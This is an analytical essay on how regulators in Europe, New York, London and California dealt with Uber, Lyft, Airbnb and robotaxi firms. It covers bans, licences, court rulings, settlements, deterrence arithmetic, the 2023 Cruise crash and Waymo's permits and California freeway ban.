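Germany's taxi trade got UberPop, Uber's unlicensed service, banned less than a year after its introduction there in April 2014. Hamburg ordered the service to stop within days of its July launch in the city, and in September a court granted a nationwide injunction to Taxi Deutschland, which ran a taxi-hailing app. Taxi companies organised sting operations to catch drivers who kept offering the service. In March 2015 a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban.

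Thelen reports that so few drivers signed up with Uber that passengers faced long waits even in Munich. The taxi industry appeared in 58 percent of the German newspaper articles about Uber that she collected and 23 percent of the American ones.

One drawback of the ban was that by 2018 Uber's app in Berlin did little more than call ordinary taxis. The head of Germany's competition authority had welcomed Uber and suggested reforming the taxi market, and an expert commission had warned against protecting outdated businesses. Uber has since grown in German cities by working with licensed hire-car firms, so the ban determined who could drive for Uber but did not stop it from operating.

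In Sweden, the dispute over tax was about missing records. The authorities had relied on taximeters to see what drivers earned. Uber's drivers had meters too, but typically set them to a minimum fare of 90 kronor whatever the length of the trip, and passengers' payments went through the Netherlands, where Swedish officials could not see them. A government commission proposed replacing the meter with equipment that would make data from the apps available to the tax authorities. Like New York, Sweden was prepared to let the company continue in return for information.

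Uber campaigned to change the law in the Netherlands but failed. *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy* attributes this to two factors. Users' approval is hard to turn into new law where the existing system is deeply established, and Uber's strategies did not fit together.

### Transport or technology?

In Europe, as in California, Uber called itself a technology company. Elite Taxi, an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued it for unfair competition, and the Spanish judge asked the EU's Court of Justice what kind of service Uber provided. The answer mattered because EU law limits how governments can restrict online services but leaves them largely free to regulate local transport.

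In December 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber's service with non-professional drivers was a transport service. It reasoned that those drivers would not have been in the business without the app, and that Uber had decisive influence over their terms, including the maximum fare. The ruling left each country free to decide how to regulate such services, so Uber continued to face different rules across Europe. Two years later the same court classified Airbnb as an online service, partly because hosts set their own prices and had other ways to find guests.

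### London's licence refusals

Transport for London had a more powerful tool than New York had in 2015, because Uber's London business depended on a single operator's licence. In September 2017 it refused to renew that licence. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes, checked drivers and explained its use of Greyball. A petition against the decision gained 500,000 signatures within hours, according to Thelen.

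Uber could keep operating while it appealed, and an unelected magistrate decided the appeal. By the hearing in June 2018, Uber had accepted that the refusal was justified and changed its practices. The magistrate granted it a 15-month licence. In November 2019 Transport for London again refused to license Uber, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Another magistrate granted Uber an 18-month licence in September 2020.

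London therefore never lost the service. But Uber had to prove repeatedly that it had fixed specific faults, and each short licence gave the regulator another chance to check.

The licence did not cover drivers' pay, and drivers took that question to court. In *Uber v Aslam*, in February 2021, the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the drivers who had sued were "workers", a category between employee and contractor that carries a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. The judges based their decision on the control Uber had in practice rather than on the written contracts. Uber set fares, penalised drivers who declined too many trips, and restricted their contact with passengers. The court also held that time drivers spent logged in and ready to accept trips was working time. Uber began paying the minimum wage the next month, but only from the moment a driver accepted a trip.

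### The Platform Work Directive

The drivers in *Aslam* waited more than four years for a final ruling after first winning at an employment tribunal. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, is meant to make such cases easier. If a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that, under the directive, only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker.

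A directive generally has to become national law before workers can rely on it against a company. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver survey reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers.

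Eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, pressed the federal government to produce one. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), no government had voted against the directive, and only Germany had abstained, because its coalition was divided. The blog calls the result a "veto of delay", because a government that would not vote against a law can still delay it at home by doing nothing. The Court of Justice can fine countries for this, but usually long after the deadline. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing protections.

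The directive also obliges companies to tell workers the main factors in their automated decisions. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) tests what this might cost by simulating 500 drivers in Manhattan, using a language model for each driver to try to maximise that driver's income. The platform sometimes offered idle drivers money to move to another area. The models declined about 80 percent of these offers when they could not read the platform's rules, and about 25 percent when they could. Disclosure cost the platform 3.7 percent of its profit if it sent drivers to places where it had just missed customers, and nothing if it moved them according to a forecast of demand. Real drivers may behave differently, but the result gives some reason to doubt that disclosure must be expensive.

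### Why these cases turned out differently

| Case | Did the company hold a licence? | Who had authority? | What did courts do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing in California | Not for private-car rides | State commission | Little before the 2013 rule | A new legal category with no cap |
| Ride-hailing in New York | Yes | City commission | Upheld the pay rule | Cap, pay floor and continuing data |
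| Home rentals in New York | No | State made the ban, city enforced it | Blocked the data law, later allowed registration | Most short-term listings disappeared |
| UberPop in Germany | No | Mainly city governments | Banned it nationwide | Service closed |
| Uber in London | Yes | Transport for London | Restored the licence twice | Service continued on short licences |

Having a single competent authority does not explain which public bodies kept or regained control, though it does help a regulator act on what it learns. California had one and let the companies operate, while Germany divided authority among its cities and shut UberPop down. The TLC could use the same records to set pay, detect lockouts and rewrite its formula, whereas San Francisco had a traffic problem but no power to regulate the ride-hailing cars.

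Uber faced organised opponents almost everywhere, including in places where it won. How quickly they acted and whom they represented mattered more than their presence. German taxi associations went to court before Uber had many users. In New York, the opposition became more effective when it included Uber drivers.

Courts sided with whoever had the better legal argument, which was not always the regulator. Lyft failed to overturn New York's driver pay rule, but Uber later won a ruling that made the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission justify a pay increase more fully before reissuing it.

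An existing licence seems the most useful of these factors, provided that the company holds it and that suspending it would affect the whole business. Officials can withhold it without needing a new law each time. New York eventually created similar leverage over home rentals also, by making registration a condition of every booking.

Even so, neither New York nor London took ride-hailing away from its users. New York did remove most home rentals, although they were already popular. Airbnb's guests were mainly visitors who could not vote in the city, unlike the neighbours and hotel workers who wanted stricter rules.

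## What fines and settlements achieved

Many of the largest cases against Uber and Lyft ended in settlements, which are agreements that close an enforcement case without a final ruling. The company usually pays money and makes promises about its future conduct.

A case typically starts with an investigation. If the agency believes it has found a violation, it sues or, where the law allows, imposes a penalty itself. The company can appeal, which often postpones payment. Both sides then face legal costs and some chance of losing, so they have reasons to settle. In a settlement, the agency gets money sooner and sometimes obtains commitments that a court might not have ordered. The company pays less than it might have and avoids a ruling that other agencies or drivers could use against it. Without that ruling, the public doesn't get an answer to the legal question.

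Settlements usually need approval. Under the test in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting the Settlement Agreement* (2021), a settlement must be reasonable in light of the whole record, lawful and in the public interest. The commission's policy also favours settlements, which weighs against changing one that no party contests. Once its enforcement staff and a company have agreed, the commissioners have little reason to demand more.

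### California's demand for details of assaults

In December 2019 Uber published a safety report that counted 5,981 reports of sexual assault and harassment on its US trips in 2017 and 2018. No regulator had required it. Two weeks later Robert Mason, a judge at the CPUC, ordered the company to answer questions about the report. For every incident in California from 2017 to 2019, he wanted the date, time and place, a description, the name and contact details of each witness, and the identity of each person who had received the complaint. He also asked who had written and approved the report.

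Uber objected that the witness is often the victim, and that its answers would go to a mailing list of almost 300 people. In January 2020 Mason let Uber file the details of incidents under seal, so that only the commission would see them. Uber still refused, saying that giving victims' names to state officials without their consent could traumatise them again and discourage other people from reporting assaults. It did answer questions about how it investigated complaints and trained drivers, and it asked the full commission to reconsider the order. Almost eleven months passed without a ruling on that request.

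On 14 December 2020 Mason found that Uber had no legal excuse and fined it $59,085,000. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Mason* (2020) shows how he reached that figure:

26 offences × 303 days × $7,500 a day = $59,085,000

The size of the fine depended heavily on how Mason counted offences. Uber had left seven questions unanswered, but he treated each missing piece of information as a separate offence, so a person's name, job title, contact details and responsibilities counted as four. He also counted the ten items about incidents twice, because Uber had disobeyed both the original order and the order to file under seal. The fine would have been about $36 million if he had counted each item once, and about $16 million if he had counted each question once.

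The daily rate could also have been much higher. California law allows fines of up to $100,000 a day for an offence by a public utility. Uber had agreed in other lawsuits that it was a public utility, because that status exempted it from a state law against selling below cost, but it told the commission that it was not one. Mason used the lower rate for booked-car services and left the question of Uber's status for later.

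He also ordered Uber's permits suspended if it did not pay and answer within 30 days. Uber appealed, so neither the fine nor the suspension took effect.

### Whose privacy was at stake?

The Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network (RAINN), which supports victims of sexual violence, appealed two days before Uber did. It argued that survivors' informed consent was needed even with the files sealed, according to Orcutt in *California Public Utilities Commission Imposes $59 Million Penalty Against Uber*. RAINN was not wholly independent, because it worked with Uber on training drivers about sexual misconduct (Los Angeles Times, 2021). But the California Coalition Against Sexual Assault (2020), which oversees the state's 84 rape crisis programmes, also raised concerns, warning that the fine could intimidate survivors out of coming forward and discourage companies from working on the problem.

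The commission had some good answers. It needed details to check whether Uber was dealing with complaints properly. It had also handled confidential files for decades, and an employee who leaked one would commit a crime. But those safeguards concern leaks, while RAINN objected that a survivor who had told Uber about an assault had not agreed to tell the state.

Uber (2021) made another strong point in its appeal. Mason's December decision told the company to work with the commission's staff on a system of codes to replace victims' names. Uber said that he had not allowed anonymous data before then, and that he was fining the company for the months when he had demanded names.

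That argument applies to only part of the fine. Four of the 26 offences, worth about $9 million, concerned the names and contact details of witnesses. Eight more, worth about $18 million, concerned when, where and how the incidents happened, which might also identify a victim in some cases. The remaining 14, worth almost $32 million, concerned people who had written or approved the report or received complaints. Uber also cited its employees' privacy, but one of the report's authors had testified for the company under her own name at a public hearing.

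### From $59 million to $150,000

Uber, RAINN and the commission's enforcement staff negotiated from March to July 2021, with two of the commission's judges as mediators. The commission approved their settlement on 2 December. Uber paid a $150,000 fine. It also paid $5 million into a state fund for victims of violence and $4 million for training, recommendations for the industry, and an evaluation of how ride-hailing companies handle reports of violence.

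The California Public Utilities Commission cut Uber's $59 million fine to $150,000, a reduction of 99.7 percent. Even counting the $9 million for safety, the total was only about 15 percent of the original amount. Chapman's (2021) headline, *Uber's $59 Million Assault Data Fine Slashed to $150,000*, focused on the formal fine, while the commission's *CPUC Issues Proposal That Would Penalize Uber $9 Million* (2021) presented the larger payment as the penalty.

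The commission also gave up the victims' names, and its staff could ask for descriptions of no more than 15 percent of the incidents. In return, it got most of the other information it had wanted:

- Uber had 30 days to provide the date, time and place of each incident, and the employee information, under seal.
- In later reports it would replace identities with codes, and it would ask witnesses to new incidents whether the commission could contact them.
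- The commission's staff would send future requests for comprehensive assault data to all ride-hailing companies, including Lyft.
- Uber acknowledged in writing that the commission had broad authority to protect public safety.

The commission welcomed the last of these as a "refreshing departure" from Uber's 2013 claim that it was a software company. But state law had confirmed the commission's authority over ride-hailing since 2015, so the acknowledgement added little. The codes were not new either, because Mason had already ordered them. But the coalition that had opposed the fine, since renamed ValorUS, called the settlement a good outcome for survivors (ValorUS, 2021).

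Uber agreed to supply public versions of its annual reports for 2014 to 2020 within 60 days, though it could redact them and claim confidentiality. In 2026 the commission was still setting a deadline for those versions.

The commission conceded that there was a case for a larger fine. It kept the agreed amount because it feared losing a settlement that had taken months to negotiate, and because the courts could have taken years to resolve Uber's constitutional objections. It also gave Uber credit for cooperating in the mediation, although a year earlier Mason had found nothing to mitigate the company's conduct.

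Its claim that $9.15 million was enough to deter future violations is harder to accept. Uber's annual revenue in California exceeded $1 billion, so the payment came to little more than three days' revenue. The commission had also fined Uber about $7.6 million in January 2016, in a contempt ruling over missing data. That fine clearly did not stop Uber from refusing a different request in 2020, although its objection was more principled the second time.

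The penalty was for withholding information and did not compensate anyone for an assault. Passengers sued separately. Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reports that Uber settled with a Texas woman just before the third test trial in a large group of federal cases.

### Larger sums and longer delays

The largest payments concerned money that drivers had lost. As the table shows, they generally came much later than the California settlement. The delay is the time from the conduct to the agreement, or to approval in the California data case. Recipients often waited longer.

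| Case | Conduct | Agreement | Delay | Sum | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission and Uber | Late 2013 to 2015 | January 2017 | About 2–3 years | $20 million | No misleading claims about earnings or car finance |
| CPUC and Uber, assault data | From January 2020 | July 2021, approved December | About 2 years | $9.15 million | Coded data on assaults |
| New York attorney general, Uber and Lyft | 2014 to 2017 | November 2023 | About 6–10 years | $328 million | Pay floor outside New York City, paid sick leave |
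| Australian taxi class action and Uber | 2014 to 2017 | March 2024 | About 6–10 years | A$271.8 million | Payment only, no admission of liability |
| Massachusetts attorney general, Uber and Lyft | Several years of alleged underpayment | June 2024 | Almost 4 years from the lawsuit | $175 million | Pay floor, benefits, annual audits |
| California, three cities and Lyft | 2016 to 2020 | October 2026 | About 6–10 years | $272.5 million | Payments to drivers for past work |

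The federal case was about how Uber recruited drivers. According to the FTC, Uber's website said the median UberX driver in New York made more than $90,000 a year, when the median was $61,000. Uber also advertised car leases from $119 a week, while the median driver in its finance programme paid more than $200. Uber made these claims from late 2013 until 2015, when it was trying to stay ahead of Lyft, according to the Associated Press' *Uber pays $20 million to settle claims of driver deception* (2017). By the time it settled, Uber had already benefited from recruiting those drivers.

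In New York, Uber took sales tax and a fee for a drivers' benefit fund out of drivers' pay between 2014 and 2017, although passengers should have paid both. The dates come from SHRM, an association of human resources managers. After the attorney general investigated for three years (The City, 2023), Uber agreed to pay $290 million and Lyft $38 million.

Taxi and hire-car drivers, rather than a regulator, brought the Australian case. They accused Uber of conspiring to operate illegally and harm their businesses, which Uber denied. Uber settled the night before the trial, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria. The Indian Sun (2025) reported that some claimants had paid as much as A$500,000 for a taxi licence, and that appeals remained possible until July 2025.

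Private enforcement was also expensive. Startup Daily's *Nearly 9000 taxi drivers just scored $152 million from Uber* (2024) shows that little more than half of the money went to claimants, an average of roughly A$17,000 each. Most of the rest went to the lawyers and the investment fund that had paid for the case. The judge declined to reduce the fund's commission because the fund had taken a large risk for several years, according to *Andrianakis v Uber Technologies Inc and Others*, a page by the claimants' law firm, Maurice Blackburn. Without such a fund, the drivers might not have been able to sue.

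The newest large settlement concerns drivers whom Lyft treated as contractors before Proposition 22 allowed it to. California and the cities of San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego worked on the case for six years, and at least $237 million will go to drivers, according to Sumagaysay (2026), in *Lyft to pay $272 million in record-breaking settlement over drivers' compensation*. Uber is still fighting its part of the case and may go to trial. In a much smaller privacy case, Lyft agreed to pay California $1.8 million and simplify how customers opt out of the sale of their data, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'*.

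### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. Future amounts count for less, because money that the company keeps today can earn a return in the meantime. The expected cost of a penalty, in today's money, is therefore:

expected cost = p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here p is the chance of a penalty, F its size, r the yearly discount rate and t the number of years until the company pays.

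Suppose that breaking a rule earns a company $20 million at the end of each year for three years, that the chance of a penalty is one half, that the discount rate is 10 percent, and that any penalty comes at the end of the third year. All these inputs are invented. Only the two sizes of penalty, $59 million and $9.15 million, come from the California case. The gains are worth:

$20m ÷ 1.1 + $20m ÷ 1.1² + $20m ÷ 1.1³ ≈ $49.7 million

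The expected cost of the larger penalty is 0.5 × $59m ÷ 1.1³, or about $22.2 million, which leaves the company $27.5 million ahead. The expected cost of the smaller one is about $3.4 million, which leaves it $46.3 million ahead. Neither penalty would deter this company. Even if the $59 million fine were certain, it would cost $44.3 million in today's money, less than the company's gain of about $49.7 million. At even odds, the fine would have to exceed about $132 million to deter it.

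How quickly an agency acts can matter as much as the size of the fine. If the agency stopped the violation after one year and had the same even chance of collecting $59 million at that point, the company would gain $18.2 million from the violation and expect to lose $26.8 million to the fine. If the fine came after eight years instead of three, the amount needed to deter the three-year violation would rise from $132 million to about $213 million.

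Delay also makes repayment cheaper. If a company wrongly keeps $100 of a driver's pay in 2015 and returns exactly $100 in 2023, the driver has in effect given it an interest-free loan. At a 10 percent discount rate, the repayment costs the company only about $47 in 2015 money, so it comes out ahead even though it was certain to pay.

The formula also shows why settling for much less than the original fine can weaken later cases. A company whose $59 million fine was reduced to $9.15 million will expect a penalty closer to the lower figure when it decides whether to obey the next order. In Portland, F was zero because the city imposed no penalty for Greyball.

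Real companies also face lawyers' fees, bad publicity and lawsuits by other people. The example also fits running an illegal service or underpaying drivers better than withholding the assault data, which probably earned Uber little directly. A penalty that cancels all the gains is not always desirable. One large enough to stop ride-hailing in 2012 would have deprived passengers of a service they valued.

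Mason's threat to suspend Uber's permits was potentially stronger than his fine. At $1 billion a year in California, Uber would have lost more than $80 million in revenue, though less in profit, from a one-month suspension. But the suspension would also have left passengers without rides and drivers without work, so Uber could reasonably have doubted that the commission would impose it.

### Promises that outlast the payment

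The arithmetic leaves out promises about future conduct, which may be worth more to drivers than the payment. The best example is the Massachusetts deal described in the state Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Nation-Leading Settlement with Uber and Lyft* (2024). It guarantees drivers at least $32.50 an hour, rising with inflation, along with paid sick leave, insurance against injuries at work and the right to appeal if a company removes them from its app. Those who drive more than 15 hours a week for the two companies combined also get help paying for health insurance.

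The pay floor, like the Proposition 22 guarantee, covers only active driving time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Lyft Reach Deal With Massachusetts on Driver Benefits* (2024). A driver who is active for 40 minutes of an hour is therefore guaranteed $21.67, compared with $12 plus a mileage payment in the earlier California example.

Massachusetts had sued because it thought the drivers were employees. The settlement left that question unresolved, as GBH (2024) reported, so the state gave up the chance of a ruling that could have given drivers the full protection of employment law. But Uber and Lyft were preparing a ballot measure for November 2024 to rewrite that law, and they dropped it as part of the deal. If the state had won in court and then lost the vote, drivers might have received less than the settlement gave them.

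This danger was real in California. State officials sued in 2020, and voters approved Proposition 22 later that year. Six years of litigation produced a large payment from Lyft for earlier work, but its drivers are still contractors. The British drivers in *Uber v Aslam*, however, won lasting rights by refusing to settle. Whether settling is better therefore depends on how likely the company is to change the law before or after it loses.

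Settlement promises also differ in how much they add to existing law. According to Fortune (2023), New York's settlement introduced a minimum of $26 an hour for drivers outside New York City, where the city's pay rule did not apply. The 2017 federal order mostly prohibited deception that was already illegal, although it made a repeat offence a violation of a court order. Massachusetts required annual audits, so it is more likely to notice a broken promise than an agency that has to wait for complaints, and it can ask a court to enforce the terms.

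A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, so a new competitor in Massachusetts would not owe its drivers $32.50 an hour. New York City's pay rule covers every large ride-hailing service, and the city could rewrite it when companies started locking drivers out of their apps. Massachusetts would generally need the companies' agreement, a court order or a new law to make a similar change.

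## Robotaxis, which needed a permit first

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Robotaxis fall between ride-hailing and AI agents. A private company puts an autonomous system on public streets, but in California it needs permits first.

In December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the state's testing rules did not apply because an employee sat ready to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the cars' registrations within about a week, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber had made a similar argument for UberX, but this time the service had only a handful of cars and few people had tried it, so stopping it upset almost nobody.

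### Who controls a robotaxi

The California DMV decides whether a driverless car may use the state's roads. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy them commercially. It must state where and in what conditions the cars are designed to drive, and satisfy the DMV that they pose no unreasonable risk. In September 2021 the California DMV (2021) announced deployment permits for Waymo and for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM).

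The CPUC decides whether the company may charge passengers. Walker Smith and Wansley explain in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that the agency's ride-hailing category covers only cars with drivers, so it used its older authority over booked cars to allow free trial rides from 2018 and paid ones from 2020. To charge fares, a company must hold the DMV's permit, carry insurance and submit a plan for keeping passengers safe. It must also report data on every trip. An outside analyst used this data to calculate that Waymo's cars in San Francisco run empty more than 40 percent of the time. The city waited years for comparable data on ride-hailing.

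The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the vehicles themselves. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with its standards, and it has written none for self-driving software. It relies on investigations, recalls and crash reports. Since 2021 companies have had to report serious crashes within a day and others monthly, although in 2025 the agency exempted some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. A recall is often just a software update that the company sends to its cars remotely.

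Cities have almost no say. They can file objections with the CPUC, but they cannot refuse a robotaxi service or limit its size.

### Cruise in 2023

Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and Cruise made a similar request. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023) pointed out that Waymo wanted to run at all hours with no limit on fleet size. City officials also complained that police and firefighters did not know what to do when a robotaxi blocked an emergency vehicle.

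The CPUC approved both applications on 10 August 2023. The city asked it to put the approvals on hold, claiming that unlimited expansion would do serious harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a law firm's commentary, argued in response that both companies could already give free rides at any hour, so the city would have to explain why fares alone would make the services grow. An obvious explanation is that a company has more reason to add cars once they earn money.

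A Cruise car then collided with a fire engine, and the DMV made the company halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. It then started moving again, dragging her underneath.

Cruise told regulators and the public about the first collisions but did not mention the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that Cruise employees had tried to show officials the full video, often over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the complete footage and received it on 13 October.

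On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the CPUC suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the United States.

The fines were small, about $2.1 million in total, and came much later. Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500 in June 2024 and NHTSA $1.5 million that September. In November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false report. GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition, but more than a year without a driverless service in California probably hurt the business too.

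Because Cruise needed a permit, the DMV could stop it quickly, without first winning a lawsuit. The DMV acted 22 days after the crash, whereas the dispute over Uber's assault data took the CPUC about two years. Unlike Uber and Lyft in 2012, Cruise could not keep carrying passengers while it argued about a fine.

But the permit gave the DMV no information about the crash. Cruise held the recording from its car's sensors and cameras. Half of the 22 days passed before the DMV had the full video, and it might have taken much longer if the other agency had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV's own reporting rules would not have helped, because they required crash reports for cars being tested but not for cars running under a deployment permit, and even a required report would have been Cruise's own account.

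### San Francisco's lawsuit

In December 2023 San Francisco went to court to overturn Waymo's permit to charge fares. Its lawyers told the appeal court that "there are no guardrails" (Atkins, 2024, *SF Urges Calif. Panel To Rethink Waymo City Approval*). The city lost on 14 January 2025.

The city mainly complained that the CPUC had considered the safety of passengers but not of everyone else on the street. According to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, the court held that the commission could reasonably leave road safety to the DMV, which knew far more about it. The court would have overturned the commission's findings only if no reasonable person could have reached them. The judges also found that Waymo had a good record. They rejected the city's estimate that self-driving cars crash more often than human drivers, because it was extrapolated from limited data and ignored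 differences such as whether people were driving in rural areas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025).

The court added that nobody had challenged the CPUC's 2020 decision, which set the policy of focusing on passengers. This shows a drawback of writing rules early. San Francisco had no robotaxis carrying paying passengers in 2020, so the city had little experience of the problems it would later complain about. By the time it had that experience, the policy was settled and the judges would not reopen it.

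### Waymo's expansion

Waymo needs approval from both state agencies each time it adds a large area. The dates below come from *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), the CPUC letter approving the latest expansion.

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 7 |
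| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 9 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 38 |

Waymo itself accounted for almost ten of the last 38 weeks, because it did not apply to the CPUC until late January. CPUC staff later asked Waymo how it kept children from riding alone and how it would protect passengers during a major disruption.

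Local objections have not stopped any of these expansions. In 2024 the protesters included Los Angeles's transport department, San Mateo County and the city of South San Francisco, while 81 responses supported Waymo (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). In 2026 the commission received two protests and 29 supportive responses. Much of Waymo's support came from organisations with their own reasons for backing it, such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups representing blind people.

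Both of the 2026 protests came from San Diego. The Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the area's buses and trolleys, feared that stalled cars would block streets or trolley tracks. It cited a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when Waymo cars stopped at intersections. It also wanted local governments to have a say in whether the service came. Huneycutt replied that the staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules, that road safety was a matter for the DMV, and that local control belonged in Rulemaking 25-08-013, the CPUC's current proceeding on autonomous vehicle policy.

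Each step of this reasoning is defensible, but together they left the transit agency without a decision on its concern. In November 2026, after an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local officials again called for more control over where the cars can go (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

By then Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It was providing more than 400,000 trips a week early in the year, and in late 2025 it had 22 percent of the ride-hailing market within San Francisco. Its American competitors were much smaller. In early 2026 Amazon's Zoox was running a commercial service in Las Vegas, and most of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still had an employee on board.

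### New rules and a freeway ban

The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, two and a half years after the Cruise crash. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the main changes, some of which take effect in stages:

- Companies must report more collisions, along with miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.
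- Police can issue a notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law. Before a 2024 statute, they had no explicit way to do this when no one was driving.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed, location or operation in bad weather, without suspending the whole service.

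In November the DMV restricted where Waymo could drive. The company had paused its freeway service in May, after several cars entered stretches closed for construction. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases, and in late July it began returning to freeways. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

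On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Before they can return, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo said the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes largely isolated. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

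The DMV acted within six days, much faster than in the Cruise case. It probably helped that not all the evidence had to come from the company, since police officers were involved in the second incident and someone had filmed it. The penalty was also easier to impose because Waymo's passengers could still ride on ordinary streets, so the DMV did not face the choice that had made a threat to suspend all of Uber's permits hard to believe. The federal recall, however, evidently had not solved the problem.

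Cities have gained a little power too, though they still cannot decide how many robotaxis operate on their streets. From 2028, a new state law will let local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### Arizona's lighter rules

Arizona requires much less before a company starts. The company must give the state a plan for how police can deal with its cars. It must also acknowledge in writing that the cars meet federal standards and the state's registration and insurance rules, and that they can obey traffic law and reach a safe condition when something goes wrong. Regulators have no specific power to set their own safety standards, though they can suspend the registration of a dangerous vehicle. For passenger service, Arizona applies its ride-hailing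 rules, except those that make sense only for human drivers.

These rules largely date from 2018, when Uber was testing self-driving cars in the state. That March, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Walker Smith and Wansley think regulators might have prevented the crash if they had asked Uber how it kept its safety drivers attentive.

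About a week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing. A state can therefore stop a company quickly even if it never required a detailed application. California's system also lets regulators ask questions before anyone gets hurt, though this doesn't guarantee safety, since Cruise passed through every stage of that system.

California's requirements do not seem to have driven the industry away, because Arizona and California were the first two states with commercial robotaxis. But according to a California State Assembly committee paper, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, six had permits to test without one, and only Waymo was operating under a deployment permit. The rules may explain part of that narrowing, and so may the difficulty of building a self-driving car.

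### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

The best evidence for deploying robotaxis is their crash record. Researchers at Waymo compared crashes over its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in similar conditions, and found significantly fewer that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo now claims 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries and 95 percent fewer serious ones. Walker Smith and Wansley note that the company reports its own crashes and that the human baseline is open to dispute, but they do not doubt that Waymo does better in routine driving.

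An earlier study by the independent researchers Jiayu Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover found a smaller difference. In San Francisco, Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber's drivers had 15.5. The true gap is probably wider, because robotaxi companies must report even minor crashes, while many crashes between human drivers go unreported.

Deaths are too rare to compare yet. American roads have about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, and Waymo had driven about 200 million miles by February 2026. If its cars were exactly as dangerous as the average vehicle, the expected number of fatal collisions would be:

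1.33 × 2 ≈ 2.7

If fatal collisions occur independently, such a fleet would still have about a 7 percent chance (e^−2.66) of having none. Driving that distance without a fatal collision would therefore be only moderate evidence that the cars were safer. The national rate also includes rural roads and fast highways, where Waymo has done little of its driving.

California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. At the rate Chen and Shladover found for Uber's drivers, that distance would produce less than one crash on average. Testing over that distance can reveal a car that drives badly, but regulators need reports from cars already in service to tell whether one drives better than a person.

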